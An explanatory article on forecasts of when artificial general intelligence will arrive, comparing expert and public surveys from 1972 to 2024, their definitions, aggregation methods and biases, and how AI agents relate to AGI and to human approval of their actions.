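# When people expect artificial general intelligence, and how AI agents change the risk

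## What AGI forecasts and AI agents are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and the general public have given dates for its arrival that differ by decades. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, code or online accounts, with little human input between steps. Companies already sell agents, but people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Some forecasters use the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone to estimate when AGI will arrive.

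### Three thresholds for AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that not all researchers accept this definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, lists eight definitions. The last requires a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

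The surveys mostly turn on three thresholds:

| Threshold | Standard of performance | How much work must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-worker level | At least as well as a typical human | Most professions |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Every task |
| Full automation of labour | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation |

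The typical-worker wording comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The other two come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives them in full. Both AI Impacts definitions exclude work where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and cover what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

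Müller and Bostrom also called their weaker threshold HLMI, so the same abbreviation can refer to two quite different thresholds. Even specialists confuse them. Sarma and colleagues at one point used Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe Grace and colleagues' results.

Requiring a machine to do every task, rather than most tasks, pushes the forecast date back a long way. Grace and colleagues also asked about single tasks, and their respondents expected it to take 17 years for a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. A system that does nearly all office work but cannot wire a house might still reach the typical-worker level. It cannot count as HLMI, because HLMI by definition arrives only when machines can do every task.

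Researchers expect full automation of labour decades after HLMI. The gap is 56 years in the newest AI Impacts round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Yet the two should arrive at nearly the same time, since a machine that beats people at every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ, and the gap may come from how people answer questions rather than from anything about machines.

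Definitions also differ in their details. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This sets a high bar for skill but excludes physical occupations, such as electrician. The system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, whereas AI Impacts requires it to be cheaper. A footnote to the same post words the threshold differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

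AGI forecasts can also differ in which event they date. Sarma and colleagues separate the point when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades after they began adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster than factory wiring, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

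Differing definitions do not explain all the disagreement about AGI, because researchers given the same definition still disagree about whether it already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI for them as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of these researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is small and the report is second-hand, so the percentages deserve little weight.

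### Timelines and medians

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A full timeline is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that AI will have reached that level by then, so the curve never falls. The median year is when the curve reaches 50%.

Newspapers usually report only a forecast's median, which leaves out most of the forecast. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives two more points from the same curve: a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. The median is 16 years after the first date and 63 years before the second. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points and never the median alone.

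Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year to get an aggregate forecast. Averaging can produce a view that nobody holds. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the aggregate is 50%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that both are unsure.

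When Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, a quarter of the researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. His pooled curve, which takes the median respondent in each year instead of the average, reaches 50% in 2073. So the same answers can put the 50% date at 2047 or 2073, depending on which questions an analyst combines and how. Adamczewski has very little confidence that taking the median is better than averaging, and only moderate confidence in pooling the questions.

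Some medians also come with a condition attached. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this does happen, and the median answer was 2050. That is a conditional median: it leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not come before 2100 at all. To put that chance back in, multiply:

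P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given AGI before 2100)

| Year | Chance by then if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. The unconditional median comes later, when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the published points reaches that level in about 2057. This estimate is rough, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving could still have a conditional median but not an unconditional one, because their overall probability would never reach 50%.

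Forecasters also attach other conditions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures group of forecasters, assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who thinks a war or a deliberate slowdown is likely would expect later dates than these forecasts give.

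### Two ways to ask the question

Researchers can ask survey respondents either how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is within a given number of years, such as 20, or how many years it will take for the probability to reach a given level, such as 50%. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings. Someone with a settled view of how the probability rises over time would give consistent answers to both.

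AI researchers predict later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half their sample to each format. Among those asked for a year, the median answer was that HLMI would reach a 50% chance in 20 years, according to Adamczewski's table of the raw replies. Among those asked for a probability, the median was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting and averaging, the two groups' forecasts for a 50% chance were 17 and 34 years from 2023, or 2040 and 2057.

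The effect extends beyond questions about human-level machines to narrower ones, such as when machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson. Researchers who were given fixed years and asked for the probability gave a median chance of 50% by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues weight the two equally, so their well-known forecast of 2047 combines two rather different answers. A survey that uses only one format will look more optimistic or more cautious than theirs, even if its respondents hold the same beliefs.

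### One request, handled by a chat assistant and by an agent

A chat assistant answers in a conversation and leaves any action, including every payment, to the user. Suppose someone asks for a plan for four days in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros. The assistant writes an itinerary. The traveller looks up the suggested flight, finds that the price has gone up, tells the assistant and gets a new plan. If the assistant has invented a hotel, the traveller loses ten minutes looking for it on a booking site that has no record of it.

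*Why You Should Care About AI Agents* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) uses trip planning to show what an agent adds. With access to a traveller's calendar, search history and payment card, an agent could pick the dates, infer the traveller's tastes and make the bookings from one prompt.

An AI agent works in a loop. To book a trip, for example, it first makes a plan: find free days, compare flights, choose a hotel and make the bookings. It then uses a tool to carry out a step. The language model at its core only produces text, but the software around the model recognises certain text as a command, such as a flight search for given dates, and runs it. The software then passes the result back to the model. If the cheapest flight leaves on a Thursday, the agent checks the calendar for that day and changes the plan if there is a meeting. It repeats this process until it judges the job finished or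 reaches a limit that somebody set.

A person can most reliably intervene after the agent has chosen an action and before the software carries it out. For example, the booking tool can stop and show the traveller the flight, the price and a button to approve. A person can also act earlier, by withholding the card or capping what the agent may spend, or can halt the loop between any two steps if they are watching. Once the agent has paid for a non-refundable ticket, the person can only limit the damage. But a traveller who approves every search and click is using something close to a chat assistant, with more waiting. Users therefore have a reason to require approval for fewer and fewer actions, which is part of why agents carry different risks.

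The line between the two kinds of system is blurry. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even a chatbot drafting an essay from a vague prompt makes a series of choices by itself. She treats agency as a spectrum, where a system has more agency if it can complete more complex tasks without human intervention.

### Agents on the way to AGI

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a ladder of five levels for tracking its progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

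1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

Agents on the third level could spend several days taking actions for a user, according to The Edge Singapore. OpenAI's executives reportedly placed the company on the first level at the time, close to the second.

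The ladder is an internal OpenAI measure known through the press. Goldman observed that the term AGI appears on none of its five levels, so an outsider cannot tell which of them would count as AGI. OpenAI had a financial stake in the answer, because its terms with Microsoft then covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's own board would decide when AGI had arrived. The ladder shows that OpenAI saw agents as a stage on the route to AGI and not as a separate product line.

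Some definitions of AGI don't require agency. The forecasting site Metaculus has one that includes robotics but not long-running independent work, an omission that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises. A model could meet every part of that definition except robotics and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Agents might also bring AGI closer by doing AI research themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly expected agents to get better at coding and mathematics and to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

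## Early surveys of experts and the public, 1972 to 2019

In June 1972 Donald Michie, head of the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, took a questionnaire to a small conference on Lake Como in Italy. It asked when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years. Michie gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last, and later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey on human-level AI from the next three decades.

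### Michie's poll and the conference votes

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) read the answers off Michie's graph. Nobody chose five years, 1 chose ten, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. They label these numbers as percentages, but the numbers add up to 62 and Grace reports 63 respondents, so they are probably counts of people. If so, about 70% of the computer scientists chose fifty years or more.

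Grace cites the poll as evidence against the common belief that early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic. Their median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all the later surveys she knew of, which usually gave thirty to forty. She concedes that respondents who expected thirty-five years may have rounded up, since Michie seems to have offered only five options. It is also unclear how he chose his 67 respondents. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his article says little about method beyond their nationality and their closeness to the field. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes them as the audience of a lecture series in London, which doesn't fit Michie's own description.

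In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference whose audience included every living participant of the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In a multiple-choice poll, the organisers asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 41% said it would take more than fifty years, 41% said it would never happen, and 5% said it would happen within ten years.

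The organisers never published these votes, and Müller and Bostrom had to ask them for the numbers. The question sets a very high bar, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a human mind. Graduate students and a few theoreticians also attended, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide, lists AI@50 among the polls in which many voters were probably not AI experts. Another question the same day drew only 89 votes, so at least 34 of the 123 voters skipped it.

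At the 2009 AGI-09 conference for people interested in building AGI, 21 attendees filled in a paper questionnaire that was not anonymous. The response rate is unknown. They gave a 50% chance that a machine could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for a person) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed another conference and received 35 responses, a 41% response rate, with a median estimate of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Many of the same people attended both conferences. With samples this small, a difference of five or ten years means very little, and neither group represents AI researchers in general.

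### Four groups of experts, 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups to reach beyond a single conference. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
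| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

For all four groups combined, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom summarise the 50% result as 2040 to 2050, a range that includes each group's median.

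The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who answered. Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest date, while the other three groups were within two years of 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. They were also the most willing to reply. The most-cited authors' date of 2050 is a better measure of what established AI researchers expect, but it is based on 29 people.

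Respondents could tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those replies out of their averages. Seven people ticked it for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Counting those 28 as very late dates would make the 2075 figure later.

Sceptics may also have ignored the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, wrote back that it was biased and a waste of time. To check whether missing replies had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random who had not replied and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three people are too few to settle the question.

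The AI researcher Oren Etzioni also doubted the sample and ran his own poll in March 2016. He wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% in more than twenty-five, and 25% never. Etzioni asked about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" rather than a typical worker, which may partly explain why his results look far more sceptical. Walsh thinks it very difficult to draw conclusions from comparing the two polls.

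### The 2016 survey and the averaging of curves

AI Impacts' first survey of researchers had a much better sample. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that it would not attract only people with strong views on AGI. The team also compared respondents with a random set of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. The two groups could still have differed in their opinions about AI, which this comparison did not measure.

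The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, by 2061. A smaller group answered about full automation of labour and gave it a 50% chance within 122 years. The puzzling gap between the answers to the two questions was therefore present from the first round.

Grace and colleagues got to 2061 by averaging the gamma curves that they had fitted to each person's three points. The shape of a gamma curve depends on two numbers, and for each person they chose the two that brought the curve closest to the points (by least squares). If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, and there are *n* people, the group's curve is

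*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

Two people are enough to show what this does:

| | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 45% | 55% |

The average passes 50% about halfway between the two columns, so the group's median is about 15 years. Neither person holds that view, since A's probability passes 50% before year 10 and B's does so after year 20. The group's median can also move a long way when one person changes their mind. If B drops to 0% in both columns, the averages become 40% and 45%, and the group's median moves past 20 years.

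Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who took it in North America said 74 years. The published forecast of 45 years, or 2061, lies between these two groups. Seniority and citation counts did not predict researchers' forecasts. If the forecasts came mostly from technical knowledge, one would expect seniority and citations to predict them better than region does, so the regional split is a good reason not to rely too heavily on 2061.

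A gamma curve always climbs towards 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Forecasting AI Progress* that this affects the far end of the group's curve. They prefer to take the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters across all respondents and draw a single curve from those medians, so that a few extreme respondents have less influence. Reworking the 2016 answers this way moved the 50% date for HLMI only slightly, from 2061 to 2058.

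Zhang and colleagues also ran the next survey, mostly in the autumn of 2019. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, got 524 responses and could use 296 for the forecasts. Most of the others had skipped the forecasting questions, and 12 had given probabilities that did not rise over time. The threshold was lower this time, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060, no earlier than before, although a lower threshold should have brought it forward. Respondents may have paid little attention to the exact definition, or researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic since 2016.

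A little evidence suggests that researchers became more pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues repeated the original questions with the 352 people surveyed in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their old answers. The 50% date for those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift is not statistically significant and may be noise. But the main 2019 sample was more optimistic than the 2016 researchers about several narrower tasks, such as assembling any LEGO set.

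### The first comparisons with the public

Early in 2017 Walsh put the same question to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 lay readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles from universities. He gave all three groups Müller and Bostrom's definition.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
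| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| News-site readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' date for a 50% chance was more than two decades earlier than the experts'. The experts' 90% dates are less reliable than the other dates because the latest specific year offered was 2100, and Walsh had to interpolate anything later.

These readers were also unrepresentative of the public. They were fairly young, 85% had a degree, and they had found the survey at the end of an article about an AI program that had just beaten top poker players and about which jobs machines might take. Someone who finishes such an article is probably interested in AI and has just had a reason to think it is moving fast.

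In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. It asked for the chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter of the study, gives the median forecasts as a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe averaged the individual curves as Grace and colleagues had done, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061.

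Much of that gap could come from the definitions, since the researchers had answered about machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Zhang and Dafoe suspect otherwise because they think the gap is too large, and they cite a July 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The median American in the pilot gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027 and 62% by 2037. According to the Center for the Governance of AI chapter, the pilot used the researchers' 2016 definition. But the wording printed there is about computer systems "that can operate with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much weaker threshold. So the pilot can't show what the public would have said about the strict threshold, although it was cited for that purpose.

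The poll included 195 respondents with degrees in computing or engineering. Their median estimate was 50% by 2028, compared with 54% for everyone else. Both groups gave 70% for 2038, but for 2068 the technical group gave 73% and the others gave 88%. A general technical education therefore seems to make little difference to the early dates. However, everyone in the poll saw the same easy definition, so this comparison can't show how a harder one would have changed the answers.

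Other surveys support the conclusion better than the pilot does. Walsh gave everybody the same definition and still found a gap of 22 years. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave researchers a threshold very close to the one the public had seen a year earlier, yet the researchers' 50% date was 2060. The public gave only probabilities for set years, while some researchers gave years for set probabilities. Researchers' forecasts come out later when they give probabilities for set years. If the same is true of lay people, this format made the public's forecasts look later than they really were, and the real gap was wider.

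The public's 50% date of 2026 is less clearly a considered forecast. People who have never thought about the question may well pick a probability near the middle of the scale, and 54% is near the middle. Because the earliest year offered was ten years away, a sample of such people would produce a 50% date about ten years off, whatever the state of AI. Some respondents must have given the question more thought, since the medians rose sensibly for later years. In some later polls, the public instead expected AGI later than the experts did.

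### Judging the early dates in December 2026

Only a few of the early dates fall before the end of 2026:

| Forecast | What had to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Michie's respondents, median answer | Adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 10% chance | Typical-worker level | 2022 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey, 10% chance | HLMI | 2025 |
| Walsh's news-site readers, 10% chance | Typical-worker level | 2026 |
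| Zhang and Dafoe's American adults, 50% chance | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 |

Michie's respondents gave a number of years without a probability, so their answers can be shown to be wrong. The 18 who said twenty years or less were wrong by 1992. The 19 who said fifty were wrong by 2022, unless one counts that year's AI as equal to an adult human, which would be hard to justify.

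The Americans' date is harder to judge because people still disagree about whether the event has happened. About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said that AGI already exists. But the 2018 question makes no exception for physical work, and robots still cannot match the median plumber or hotel cleaner, so on a plain reading the event has not happened.

Even so, the forecast was not wrong, because a 50% chance of AGI by 2026 also means a 50% chance that it comes later or never. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. With many such forecasts, one could check whether about half came true, but AGI will arrive at most once.

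The missed date is weak evidence that the researchers forecast better than the public. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. If we use that as a rough figure for 2026 and set aside their stricter threshold, they gave about a 90% chance of no arrival, while the public gave 50%. This favours the researchers by less than two to one.

Scoring a forecast at a single date can also be unfair. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks an event is likely by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. The forecast gets a bad score although it was nearly right. Scoring a full curve is fairer because it includes a probability for every date.

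The 2016 survey allows a better test, because Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones. The researchers gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of happening within ten years, that is, by mid-2026. They expected even odds of a machine folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker in under six years, and of one writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades in just under ten. If the probabilities were sound, one would expect at least 10 of the 20 milestones to have happened by now. The milestones are not independent, though, because a single advance in language models could achieve the essay, the translation and several of the question-answering tasks at once.

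## Surveys of AI researchers after 2022

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys.

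| Round | Researchers in the analysis | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, the response rates for those years come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. Portfolio gives the original 2022 result, 2059, which became 2060 after Grace and colleagues made small changes to their code and data cleaning.

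### Why the date came forward

The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 was probably a real change of opinion. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who gave years for set probabilities, and found that a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 surveys if opinion had stayed the same. They had also widened the sample from two conferences to five conferences and a journal, but researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the old ones. The question format can't explain the change either. Respondents who are given fixed years always forecast later dates, but in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, three years earlier than the 2022 forecast for both formats combined.

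It is less clear why the researchers changed their minds. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers may have reacted to what the new models could do or to the excitement around them.

The answers about single tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the 50% dates came forward by one year on average, and eleven moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move earlier, but one would still expect fewer than eleven to move later after a year of fast progress. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI also moved little, from 2029 to 2027. Most of the change in the HLMI forecast was in the later dates, for which researchers have the least evidence.

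In the December 2024 survey, the 50% date moved another five years earlier, to 2042. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, 21 months later. The researchers surveyed had not seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

### Who answered

For each round, AI Impacts looks up the email address of everyone who published at its chosen venues in a recent year and writes to each person individually. In 2023 it contacted around 20,000 people. In the invitation, it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It announced the survey beforehand, sent several reminders and paid people about $50 to take part. It also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered them.

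The 2023 survey's 15% response rate was below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys cited by AI Impacts, but in that analysis the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a 4% response rate. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

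People who never replied matter more, but they distort the result only if their views differ from those of the people who did. To check, the team looked up demographic details for a large number of them. Most groups responded at similar rates, with two exceptions. Women took part about two-thirds as often as the average, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia took part 84% as often as the average, and they expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date than 2047. If these researchers were half the field, the correction would be roughly 0.16 × 0.5 × 11, or about one year.

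Demographic checks can't show whether people with particular opinions about AI were more likely to reply. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts tested for the opposite bias, that people alarmed about AI were overrepresented. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that alarmed respondents didn't skew the risk answers, but it is weaker evidence that the dates are unbiased, because researchers who find the idea of human-level AI silly may not reply at all.

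In 2024 the team provided a link where people who declined the survey could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

The 2024 sample has more problems than the 2023 one. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, 2042 is a little too late as a summary of what the field expects. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 round had 2,778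 respondents.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In 2023, the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in 2024. Even the 2024 gap is more than four times the largest change in the HLMI date between consecutive surveys.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI and another 774 about full automation. The definitions differ mainly in scope, with HLMI covering "every task" and full automation covering "all occupations". Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Before answering, the full automation group estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and did the same for an occupation they thought would be among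 the last to be automated.

The two dates should be nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues are not sure why they aren't. They suggest several explanations, each of which would change how to interpret the 2047 date.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 may be purely a framing effect, with researchers giving different dates for the same event because it was described in two ways. If so, both dates represent their forecast equally well, and quoting only 2047 means selecting the earlier one.

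The order of the questions could also have mattered. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about the hardest job they can think of, has specific obstacles in mind, while someone who reads the words "every task" may not think of any. This would make 2047 the less carefully considered answer, which would be a reason to favour later dates. But dwelling on the hardest cases may make people too cautious.

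The assumption about undisrupted science makes 2047 a conditional date, so researchers who expect a disruption would really put HLMI later. This can't explain the whole gap, though, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the two questions concern the same event and that a disruption would stop it from happening. Then

P(full automation by year *t*) = P(no disruption by year *t*) × P(HLMI by year *t*, given no disruption).

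Adamczewski's points on the HLMI curve were 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. Full automation does not reach 10% until 2037, so it is below 10% in 2031. If disruption alone explained the gap between the two forecasts, the chance of a disruption by 2031 would have to be more than half. In 2110 full automation is just under 50%, so the chance of a disruption by then would have to be only about 40%. The chance that a disruption has already happened cannot fall over time, so something else must explain at least part of the gap.

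While testing the questions, Grace and colleagues noticed that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", which is another possible explanation. If so, the 2047 date applies only to desk work, and it would be wrong to use it for nurses or builders. The respondents' examples count against this. When they named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, they mostly picked jobs rather like their own, with 91 answers in computing and mathematics and 77 in the sciences. The next most common categories were healthcare, management and the arts. Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these five categories involve little physical work.

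Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to consider only what machines could do, and instead predicted when employers would actually replace everyone. In that case, 2047 would be a forecast of what machines can do and 2116 a forecast of what happens to jobs, so both could be right. Reporting 2047 as the year when machines take everyone's job would then be wrong by decades.

Framing and question order seem the most likely main causes, partly because the HLMI answers also look odd beside the answers about single tasks. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. They gave HLMI, which covers every task, an even chance within 24 years, although one task should not take longer than all of them. The mismatch is partly excusable, since human mathematicians had spent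 decades on most of these problems without success, and a machine could be better than they are without solving one. Different respondents also answered the two questions. Still, respondents do not seem to have gone through the hard tasks one by one when asked about "every task".

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the remaining four fifths would take another 20. The median was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only modest support for the earlier date, because each respondent judged a single area, and machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

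### Three milestones for 2028

The dates for human-level AI are too far off to check, but some of the 2023 forecasts fall due soon. The researchers gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to AI that could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a new song indistinguishable from a real one by a hit artist such as Taylor Swift, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. (To fine-tune a model is to train an existing one further on new examples.)

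A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A milestone can therefore be met without anyone having done the task, which makes it easier to reach than it looks and harder for an outsider to check.

The fine-tuning milestone has very probably been met. In April 2026 the best AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, according to a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute used in its survey. Setting up a simple fine-tuning run on a small open model would take a skilled person about that long, since free software handles most of the steps. The payment site milestone has probably been met as well. The site is a larger project, and mistakes in its security would be expensive, but a laboratory would have a year to build a system for this one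 purpose and faces no obvious obstacle.

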